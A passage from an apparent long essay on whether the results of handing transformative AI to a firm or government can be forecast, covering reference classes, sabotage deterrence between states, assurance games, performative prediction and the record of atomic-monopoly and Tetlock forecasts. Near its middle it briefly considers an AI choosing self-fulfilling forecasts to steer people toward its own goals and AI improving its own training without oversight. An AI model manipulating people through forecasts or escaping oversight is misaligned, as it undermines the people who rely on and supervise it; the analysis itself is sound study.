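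Betting on the stronger player also means assuming that the opponent is weaker, but a firm or government with transformative AI may have rivals whose systems are just as good. It also means assuming that the player can steer events, which may be hard when uncertainty grows quickly. According to AI Impacts, a pinball's path becomes unpredictable after about twelve bounces because each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that the way uncertainty builds up limits intelligence itself.

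However, steering an outcome takes less foresight than predicting it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that a thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it reacts to changes in temperature. The prediction that a holder will get what it wants is therefore most reliable for things it can measure and correct often, such as unpaid taxes, and much less reliable for something that happens once, such as a war.

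### Looking for a precedent

Forecasters who have no theory to calculate from usually count similar cases. They look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. The third argument for unpredictability is that AI has none:

1. Without a good theory, a reliable probability requires a base rate from similar cases.
2. No earlier technology could substitute for most mental work at once.
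3. So transformative AI has no reference class.
4. So nobody can give reliable probabilities for what follows a transfer.

The first premise seems right, and its exception matters. Two astronomers used Newton's mechanics to work out where to look for Neptune, with no base rate for undiscovered planets. But nobody has a theory of firms or governments that is nearly that good. The second premise also seems right. Steam engines replaced muscle, and computers took over arithmetic and filing, but both left most of the thinking to people.

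The third step is the doubtful one, because any event belongs to many classes. A government takeover of OpenAI would belong to the class of events involving a new technology, the class of nationalisations, and probably the class of chief executives losing their jobs, which has thousands of members. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem, and for AI there may be too many classes to choose from.

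The choice of comparison makes a large difference even among technologies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear weapons in its dangers, to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones in how it spreads. These comparisons could lead to different predictions of how long a single holder would keep its lead.

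| Precedent | How long one holder kept its lead | Why it is like AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent protected his improved engine for 31 years, until 1800 | It changed work in many industries | Each engine took skilled labour to build; software copies in minutes |
| Electricity | No one firm led everywhere, but local utilities kept monopolies for decades, often at regulated prices | It spread as factories reorganised around it | A power station can't help design its successor |
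| Computing | IBM dominated for about three decades, then lost its lead as personal computers spread | A few producers serve a great many users | Until recently, people had to specify each step |
| Nuclear weapons | The American monopoly lasted four years | Governments see it as a matter of survival | Bombs need rare materials and do no useful work |

The answers range from four years to several decades, and a forecaster can get almost any of them by choosing the precedent. The choice of precedent also affects forecasts of who benefits. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. A forecaster who starts from steam power will therefore expect owners to gain long before workers do, while one who starts from nuclear weapons will think mainly about governments and war and have no precedent for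 wages.

It seems better to choose a reference class separately for each question. Ordinary company takeovers are a reasonable guide to whether senior managers would stay. All four technologies are poor guides to whether employees could restrain a holder, because their holders all needed workers. Mine owners needed miners, IBM needed programmers, and even a nuclear arsenal needs crews. A holder whose AI can do most mental work may need far fewer people, and none of the precedents covers that case.

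### Normal technology or a strange future

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to change a great deal, as electricity did, but over decades, because firms, laws and habits take time to adjust. Makrehchi partly agrees. He finds no true singularity in history, only rapid changes, such as the printing press, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, that people eventually controlled with new norms and institutions. If this pattern holds, the existing record of firms and governments should remain a fair guide for many years.

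But "people eventually brought it under control" covers very different futures. Victorian Britain and Stalin's Soviet Union both industrialised, and both built institutions to manage the result. Anyone deciding who should hold an AI wants to know which kind to expect. Makrehchi also calls AI predictable in its median effects, with a small chance of something far more extreme. That description holds only if the extreme outcomes have well under half the probability, which his opponents deny.

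Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, illustrates how fast the opponents expect the world to change by imagining someone who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences it as five years. The monasteries are gone by March of the first year, and railways appear in January of the fourth. People who expect change at this speed think it foolish to plan around present institutions. Some animal advocates, for example, predict that farming lobbies will still obstruct cultivated meat after AI has made it cheap. The opponents reply that nobody has explained why today's lobbies would have any power by then. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mocks people who accept that machines will take their jobs but expect their shares in AI companies to make them owners of galaxies.

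These are good objections to assuming that today's politics will survive, but they don't show that it won't. Someone who says that nobody can know what follows transformative AI can't consistently claim to know that courts and shareholders will have no influence. Kokotajlo's own example is mixed evidence, because England in 2020 still had a monarch, a Parliament and the University of Oxford, though the monarch no longer ruled. A forecast that an institution will last may therefore be correct and still mislead people about who has power.

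Much of the dispute depends on whether people will continue to limit how fast things change. If change has to wait for judges, builders and voters, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right. If AI systems do most of the research and run most of the firms, there is less reason to expect the old delays. Makrehchi proposes tests that bear on this. One is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight. Anthropic's account of Claude speeding up work on its successors comes close to meeting this test, but falls short because people still supervise the work. Another test is whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. This test is sensible, but the transfer will probably have happened before anyone knows the result.

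### Who gains from saying that nobody knows

Some critics think talk of an unknowable future is a way of getting power. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to mean the promise of a technology that will transform civilisation at some undefined date. Ordinary hype fades when a product promised soon disappoints, but hardly anyone can check a promise without a date, and money and attention keep arriving in the meantime. Firms can present artificial general intelligence as near to argue for immediate investment and against regulation, and as distant to avoid being held to account for not having built it.

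He compares this to the way companies manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change to delay regulation. He also points to Worldcoin, another of Sam Altman's ventures, which offers to verify people's identities and share out the benefits in a world changed by AI, so Altman is selling a remedy for a problem his main company is helping to create. In Belsunces Gonçalves's view, all this makes a few executives look like the natural stewards of the future and pushes democratic oversight aside.

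This may explain why people hear such claims so often, but it doesn't make the claims false. Tobacco companies were wrong about cancer because the medical evidence was against them, and they would have been just as wrong if they had been sincere. Popper had no commercial interest in arguing that nobody can foresee discoveries. Motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something, but much less when anyone can test the argument's premises. If an executive says that unreleased models show how strange the future will be, it is reasonable to trust him less the more he stands to gain.

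Some of the promises are also easier to check than Belsunces Gonçalves allows. He lists a 2011 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, of a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028. People can check in 2028 whether it has arrived, regardless of who profits from the prediction, although they will argue over the definition and one case can't show whether 50% was the right number.

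Both firms and governments can gain from claiming that AI is unpredictable. An executive can say that the technology is too unpredictable for officials to regulate, and an official who wants the state to take over an AI company can say that the dangers are too unpredictable to leave in private hands. Unpredictability alone supports neither argument. If nobody can foresee what a firm would do with the system, the official can't claim to know that a government would do better.

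## The argument from reactions to the transfer and to the forecast

A forecaster could know exactly what the holder of a powerful AI wanted and still be wrong about the result, because other people would respond to the transfer. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had returned and most of the board had left. A forecaster who knew only the board's aims and powers could not have predicted this.

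Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, an effect called reflexivity. If investors read that a takeover will ruin a company, they may sell their shares, and their selling may help to ruin it. The argument for unpredictability is that forecasters would have to predict all these reactions, including the reactions to their own forecasts.

### Who would react

OpenAI's employees could reverse the board's decision because the company couldn't run without them. If an AI had made staff less necessary, they could still leak documents.

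Investors would react before any transfer took place. If a rumour spread that the US government meant to nationalise Anthropic for less than its market price, shareholders would sell and lenders would hesitate. The company might then struggle to pay for chips, and the government could end up with a worse AI than the one it set out to take.

Voters react more slowly, but they can reverse a transfer completely. A Labour government nationalised most of the British steel industry in 1951, and a Conservative one began selling it back two years later. Labour nationalised it again in 1967, and the Conservatives sold it in 1988. A forecaster in 1951 would have had to predict election results to predict how state ownership would affect the industry.

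The essay *Alignment is not enough* imagines a technology company, Onus, that announces an AI which does exactly what the company intends. Its author expects other companies, terrorist groups and governments to try to get hold of the system, at the very least by cyberattack. The US government might find a national-security reason to seize it, and a competitor might build its own within months. So an AI given to a firm could end up with a government. If the chance of a seizure within three years were 50%, a three-year forecast would have to give as much weight to the possibility that a government had hastily taken over the system as to the possibility that the firm still controlled it.

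Rival states could do the most damage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would wait quietly while another finished a vastly superior AI. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who objected to a "handover".) The other country could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms. If we assume the AI is obedient, rivals no longer have to fear an accident, but they would still fear domination.

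They therefore expect sabotage. A state would begin by spying, and might then get insiders to corrupt the training data or hackers to quietly degrade the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, because it could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers, and think it already exists. Since every state can expect sabotage, none should dare to bid openly for a monopoly.

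Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government project in the American desert to alarm China, and they want states not to attack data centres that only serve consumers. On this account, moving a system from a firm to a government could provoke an attack even if the government meant to use it exactly as the firm had.

The prediction depends on conditions that are themselves hard to predict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff is stable only if states can observe and damage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but not rival governments. These conditions may roughly hold while the most advanced training runs need many thousands of chips, but that could change. Governments also don't always act on such fears. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

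Some people think that rivals would be right to feel attacked, because a powerful enough AI acting on its holder's values would change the lives of billions of people who had no say in it. Some of them would object even to the end of work or of death. A government or religious movement that expected to lose its way of life might strike first, even if the holder meant well. Critics reply that by this standard industrialisation was an act of aggression too. They add that people could buy from whichever firm sold an AI that did what its customers wanted, and that states seldom attack a neighbour just for getting richer.

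Much of this disagreement is about how fast the holder's lead would grow. Others would have time to buy, copy or adapt if it grew over decades, but may think an attack is their last chance if it grows within months. They would act on how fast they believed the lead was growing, though, and for a secret project that belief might be based on little more than rumour.

### Several outcomes from the same aims

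A forecaster who knew what everyone wanted might still be unable to work out what they would all do, and a small game shows why. Two governments, A and B, each choose whether to race for the most powerful AI they can build or to hold back. The numbers, which are invented, show how much each government values the result, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
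| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A government that races while the other holds back gets 3 instead of 4, and one that holds back while the other races gets 0 instead of 2. So whether both hold back or both race, neither gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, and the game has no others, leaving aside those in which the players choose at random. Both governments prefer mutual restraint, and each knows that the other does, but they may still race.

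A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back only if p is above two-thirds. If a forecaster whom both governments trust announces an 80% chance that each will hold back, both will, but if she announces 50%, both will race, even though their aims are the same in either case. A transfer could also change expectations, if B took the nationalisation of an American laboratory as a sign that A was about to race.

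Economists call this an Assurance game. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) uses "trackers" for people who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" for people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Hermits behave like players in the game of Chicken, in which each side wants to press on but would rather give way than collide. Two-player Chicken also has two equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.

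The threat of sabotage may create a game of Chicken. If a rival would rather put up with the holder's AI than risk a war, the holder may press on and the rival may tolerate it, or the holder may believe the rival's threats and stop. Both outcomes are consistent with the same aims. Hendrycks and colleagues can predict that the holder will stop only because they think the rival would sooner attack than submit, and that it would lose little by sabotaging the AI covertly. They may be right about China or the United States, but their forecast depends mostly on an assumption about what those governments fear most.

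In other situations, aims do determine the outcome. If racing alone were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, each government would race whatever it expected the other to do. People who think an AI race is inevitable usually have something like this in mind. Their forecast would be quite reliable if they had the payoffs right, but whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends on how much a government values supremacy, which outsiders can only guess.

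### Why past patterns may not survive the transfer

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. The standard example is the Phillips curve. For years unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments hoped to raise employment by accepting more inflation. But people came to expect the inflation and asked for higher wages in advance, and in the mid-1970s both Britain and the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at once. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers the difficulty of forecasting in public central to this critique.

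The critique applies to extrapolating from today's AI firms. Suppose someone found that these firms nearly always withdraw a model within a month if enough users complain. The pattern would hold because users can go to a competitor and staff can find other jobs. A firm that alone held transformative AI would not worry about losing either, so the pattern might disappear even if the same people ran the company. Similarly, a government may honour its contracts with an AI firm because it needs the firm's next model, but it would no longer have that reason once it owned the firm.

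This problem is more serious than a shortage of precedents, because even a forecaster with a thousand similar cases could go wrong if the transfer removed whatever had produced the pattern. She has to ask why people behaved as they did and whether they would still have those reasons afterwards. An equity stake like the one in Intel leaves a company with its competitors, customers and most of its shareholders, so the company's past behaviour should remain a fair guide. It would probably be a less reliable guide after full nationalisation, which removes the shareholders and may remove the competitors.

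Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that a policy change doesn't affect, such as people's tastes and the available technology. That helps only partly here, because a transfer of transformative AI changes what the firm or government that receives it can do, and may well change what that firm or government wants.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. If the forecaster corrected the forecast, people would react to the correction, and so on without end (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

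The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, showed that this doesn't follow. Take the chance that a government holding a powerful AI will use it to spy on opposition politicians. Let f be the chance that a forecaster publishes and a the actual chance once people have reacted. If nobody is worried, a is 60%. The higher the published figure, the more journalists and judges watch the government, and the lower the actual chance:

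a = 0.6 − 0.5f

A forecaster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because a falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If she publishes 30% instead, people relax and a rises to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% changes people's behaviour and is still correct. Setting a equal to f in a = 0.6 − 0.5f gives 1.5f = 0.6, so f = 40%.

The general proof uses a square with the forecast f along the bottom, the outcome a up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. However people react to each forecast, plotting the resulting outcomes gives a line from the left side of the square to the right. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Having no breaks, or continuity, means that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

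The forecaster doesn't have to reach that point by trial and error. In the example, her corrections would eventually approach 40%, going 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on. With a stronger reaction, such as a = 1 − 1.5f, they would swing further and further from 40%, going 50%, 25%, 62.5%, 6%, 91%. But a forecast of 40% would still come true if she published it straight away. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) argued this in *Reflexive Prediction* against the philosopher Roger Buck, who had thought their theorem relied on the corrections settling down.

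A correct forecast may exist that no one can find. Palacio-Vera observes that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe her. If people respond to her only half as strongly, so that a = 0.6 − 0.25f, the correct figure is 48% instead of 40%. He finds that forecasters can do without this knowledge if enough people are hermits, but in his model people revise their expectations after each mistake, and a single transfer may not let them do this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless a public prediction draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even for an otherwise well-behaved economy.

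### When the reaction jumps

Legislatures often do nothing until a problem seems bad enough and then act all at once. Suppose this one passes safeguards only if the published chance of abuse is above 50%, and that the safeguards cut the actual chance from 60% to 20%. Any forecast up to 50% is too low, because without safeguards the actual chance is 60%. If the forecast is above 50%, the safeguards pass and the actual chance falls to 20%, so the forecast is too high. No published forecast comes true, because the line in the square jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 50% without meeting it.

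Jumps of this kind happen in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the level of predicted risk that qualifies them for extra help.

But a jump can rule out a correct forecast only if it crosses the diagonal. If the legislature acted only on a forecast above 70%, a forecast of 60% would be correct. Few legislatures have so exact a trigger, either. If the chance of the legislature acting rose steadily from 0% at a forecast of 40% to 100% at a forecast of 60%, the line would again be unbroken, and a forecast of about 47% would be correct. The example therefore shows that correct public forecasts can be impossible, but not that they usually are.

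The sharp threshold also creates a bad incentive. A forecaster who wanted the best expected Brier score would publish 50% and score 0.25. The legislature would then do nothing, and the chance of abuse would be 60%. If she published 51%, her expected score would be slightly worse, about 0.256, but the legislature would act and the chance of abuse would be 20%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that standard scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome.

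Their work belongs to performative prediction, a field of computer science that Perdomo and three colleagues founded in 2020 to study forecasts that change what they predict. Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the reaction. For example, the forecaster would publish a 60% chance of abuse without safeguards and a 20% chance with them, and both figures would remain correct whatever the legislature did. The paired forecasts about OpenAI's best model take this form. The remedy works only if the forecast affects the outcome through the safeguards alone. If the officials running the AI also read the forecast and became more careful, 60% would be too high.

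Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem of the jump by choosing forecasts at random. In the example, a forecaster could publish 50% with probability 0.75 and 51% with probability 0.25. Abuse would then happen in half of all cases (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2), so her forecasts would be about right on average. They prove that such mixtures exist no matter how people react, and that ordinary learning methods find them after enough attempts. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) greatly reduces the number of attempts needed.

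That is useful to a bank that scores loan applicants every day, but much less useful for a transfer that happens once. Perdomo shows that forecasts can be right on average, and so pass this kind of test, but still explain none of the variation in what happens. The mixture of 50% and 51%, for example, has almost no skill.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the example without a threshold, publishing a forecast of 60% lowered the chance of abuse from 60% to 30%, so the forecast was wrong by thirty points. A forecast of 40% would have been accurate, but would have lowered the chance only to 40%. Boeken and colleagues mention forecasts of rising Covid-19 infections that led officials to impose distancing, which kept infections down. It is natural to call such a warning useful advice despite its inaccuracy, and not to count it as evidence that the future is unpredictable.

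This seems right, but the advice works only because someone correctly predicted what the reaction would do. A legislature can't choose safeguards just from knowing that abuse is likely. It needs the conditional forecast, the difference between 60% and 20%. If nobody could predict that difference, the warning might lead to useless or harmful laws.

This kind of success is also too easy to claim. When nothing happens after a warning, either the warning worked or the danger was never there. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing computers that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, but some countries that had done much less also had little trouble, which suggests that the danger was smaller than the warnings implied. If AI were transferred only once, there would be no other case to compare it with.

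A forecaster also should not publish whatever figure does the most good. Under the original equation, announcing that abuse was certain would cut the chance of abuse to 10%. If people found out that she had exaggerated and responded half as strongly, the same announcement would leave the chance at 35%, and her accurate warnings would also have less effect.

The holder of the AI could become the forecaster whom people trust most. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting well by learning how people behave and doing so by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In the game of racing and holding back, a trusted forecaster could bring about either outcome by announcing it, so a trusted holder could announce the outcome it preferred and be right. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes training methods under which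 an AI would not choose between self-fulfilling forecasts to suit any goal. Its forecast would depend on accidents such as where the process started. These methods would guard against an AI with preferences of its own, but the holder of an obedient AI could choose the starting point.

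## How forecasts of this kind have turned out

No firm or government has yet taken control of a transformative AI. The closest case to one holder having a decisive technology to itself is probably the United States from July 1945 to August 1949, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Many well-informed people tried to forecast how long its monopoly would last and what it would do in the meantime.

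### The atomic monopoly

Some forecasts about atomic bombs came early. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* describes a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which the bombs are so deadly that nations form a world government to stop anyone from using them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran America's wartime science, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that a free country could not keep the bomb secret for long.

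In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck predicted that the bomb could not remain an American secret "for more than a few years". In the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), they also wrote that an arms race was certain unless nations set up effective international control. According to Perkins (1994), the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international controls, and believed the threat could work while America alone had the bomb.

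| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1914 | The bomb would bring about a world government | No world government formed |
| Bush and Conant, 1944 | America could not keep the secret long | The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949 |
| Franck's committee, June 1945 | A monopoly of a few years, then an arms race unless nations agreed on control | Nations didn't agree, and both forecasts came true |
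| The Interim Committee, which advised on using the bomb, June 1945 | An American lead of three to ten years | About four years |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, autumn 1945 | Ranges running from 5 to 20 years | About four years |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | A Soviet bomb in about 1951 | 1949 |
| The CIA, 1946 to 1949 | Between 1950 and 1953, later "most probably" mid-1953 | 1949 |
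| Russell, 1945 to 1949 | A threat of war could force the Soviet Union to accept control | The United States never made the threat |

Franck's committee was right about the direction of events. It forecast an arms race if nuclear weapons were not brought under international control, and the American plan for such control failed at the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet test in 1949 helped to prompt NSC 68, a 1950 American government paper that called for massive military spending, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

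Forecasters did worse on timing, and most of them expected the Soviet bomb to take longer than it did. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" build one. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds that people with more access to secrets tended to be less accurate. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. In November 1945 he told the Senate that a secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years. Many of his physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought five or six years more likely.

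Gordin doesn't think the physicists had understood the problem better than Groves. The shortage of uranium and the wrecked economy did slow the Soviet project more than the physics did, as Groves expected. But neither he nor the physicists had allowed for Stalin, who could make a hungry country pay for a bomb, prospect for uranium across Central Asia and strip factories from the countries his army occupied. Stalin also had spies inside the American project, whom none of the published estimates took into account. The forecasters, who knew how to build a bomb, were most wrong about what the Soviet government could force people to do.

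The CIA had evidence that should have helped it forecast the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the United States then produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use on such a scale except in separating uranium from its ore, and the shipments were enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union had far less uranium than that, and concluded that the bomb project was going badly.

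In Steury's account, further analysis made the CIA's forecast of a Soviet atomic bomb more precise but less accurate. The analysts narrowed a range of 1950 to 1953 to a most probable date of mid-1953, which they repeated five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Burr reports that they repeated it again three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced the test to the public.

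Many forecasters also failed to say what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years to a reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and Gordin found that some people who predicted five years in 1945 were still predicting five years in 1947 and 1949. The forecasters' agreement was reassuring, but it hid the fact that their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted each other.

The worst forecasts were about how the holder would use its position. Wells expected the bomb to unite the world, and Russell expected either American coercion or a ruinous war. Russell said in Amsterdam in October 1947, according to the New Zealand agency N.Z.P.A., that a war after Russia had built up a store of bombs would end western Europe "except as a site for a few military outposts". Slate Star Codex writes that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States mostly failed to press its advantage. It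 let the monopoly lapse without conquering anyone, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, which few people in 1945 predicted.

The lesson for AI depends on why the United States held back from war with the Soviet Union. It had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, while the Soviet army was far larger than the American forces left in Europe. If American leaders held back because they couldn't be sure of winning, their restraint is no guide to how a firm or government would act if AI gave it a much bigger advantage. If they held back because they or their voters thought a war of conquest was wrong, the precedent is more encouraging, though it was set by a democracy. Both reasons probably played a part, and one case can't show how much each mattered.

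The Franck committee's correct forecast can't tell us much about forecasting skill. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that people argue for or against the possibility of long-range forecasting by listing a few hits or misses. Guesses about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from two years to never, so somebody was bound to be close, and Franck's committee might be less famous if it had been wrong. To find out whether forecasters have skill, researchers have to collect many forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

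### How well experts predict politics

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered roughly 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most of the estimates were about the next one to five years. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. This is discouraging because what a government would do with an AI depends largely on its leaders and policies. But in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) object to the popular summary that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The book didn't show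 that, and it had no results beyond five years.

The later study scored forecasts of events up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997, and the last could be scored in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. The second group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock had picked subjects that change slowly because some outcomes, such as Iceland not building a bomb, were easy to predict 25 years ahead, whereas nobody could have named the president that far in advance.

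The table gives the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues report (lower is better) and the skill scores calculated from them. The skill scores are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Subject | Years ahead | Quoting the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists | Specialists' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
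| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Borders and secessions | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Borders and secessions | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Borders and secessions | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

At 25 years, the nuclear weapons specialists' forecasts had about half the error of the base rate, even though the base rate had the unfair advantage of being calculated from how often the events happened. On average, these specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else, and forecasts about borders showed almost no skill by 25 years. Their error grew with time about two and a half times as fast as the error in forecasts about nuclear weapons.

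One forecaster's reasoning from 1997 suggests why the nuclear questions were easier. The forecaster thought that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The exceptions the forecaster saw were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was five to ten years away. A bomb programme takes years and leaves traces, whereas a border can move because an army wins a battle or a government falls, and both are hard to foresee decades ahead.

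Handing over transformative AI raises both kinds of question. Which countries could run a comparable system in ten years depends on chips, power stations and trained staff, and resembles the nuclear question. Whether the holder's government would still be in office and obeying its courts seems closer to the question about borders. The results give some support for trusting specialists on the first kind of question, but little for trusting them on the second.

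They are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. All the nuclear successes come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, which count as five cases only because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years. The first group had four nuclear specialists and the second had eleven. They spent about a minute on each country and could not choose a probability between 0% and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues describe the study as easy questions in a placid period of history, and the years after a transfer of transformative AI would be unlikely to be placid.

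A good forecasting record can also depend on a disaster not having happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell from one outcome which group estimated the risk better.

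### Whether more data or a better model would help

Tetlock's experts relied on judgment and may have known too little. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues, tested what happens when forecasters have a great deal of data. Research teams received nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. They had to predict six outcomes for the same families when the child was fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored 160 teams against answers they had held back for some of the families.

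They gave each prediction a skill score, which measured how much it improved on guessing the average. The best predictions of grades and material hardship scored about 0.2. The best predictions of eviction, the child's perseverance, a parent losing a job and a parent taking job training scored only about 0.05. Many teams used elaborate machine learning, but the best of them barely beat a simple formula with four variables that sociologists had chosen in advance.

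The challenge studied families, so its results may not carry over to governments. Averages are also easier to predict than individual cases, and an analyst with the same data could probably have forecast the share of families facing eviction quite well. But a transfer of AI has one holder, so whoever decides on it needs a forecast about that holder. The challenge suggests that a large file on a company, with every email its executives ever wrote, might improve a forecast based on a few obvious facts by less than people expect.

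The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita claims much better results for government decisions. In his method, experts list everyone with influence over a decision and score each one's position, influence and level of concern about the outcome. A computer model then calculates who would challenge whom, who would give way, and where the bargaining would end. In 1984 he published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would become Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, and they did in 1989.

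An invented example shows how much depends on the experts. On its scale, 0 means leaving an AI with its developer and 100 means full nationalisation. Each player's weight is its influence multiplied by its concern.

| Player | Position | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 0 | 30 |
| The legislature | 20 | 20 |
| The president | 70 | 54 |

Before any bargaining, the model calculates the position that has half the total weight on either side. The company and the legislature together have 50 of the total 104, just under half, so the answer is the president's position, 70. If the experts had given the company a weight of 35 instead of 30, the two would have 55 of 109, just over half, and the answer would drop to 20. The bargaining stages may reduce such jumps, but nobody can measure a company's influence to within five points.

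Bueno de Mesquita often says that his forecasting model is about 90% accurate. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who described the agency's use of the model on more than a thousand issues in the 1980s. Critics complain that the agency never published most of those forecasts, so outsiders can't check them. Feder also found that the agency's ordinary analysts were right about as often, though the model was more exact about details.

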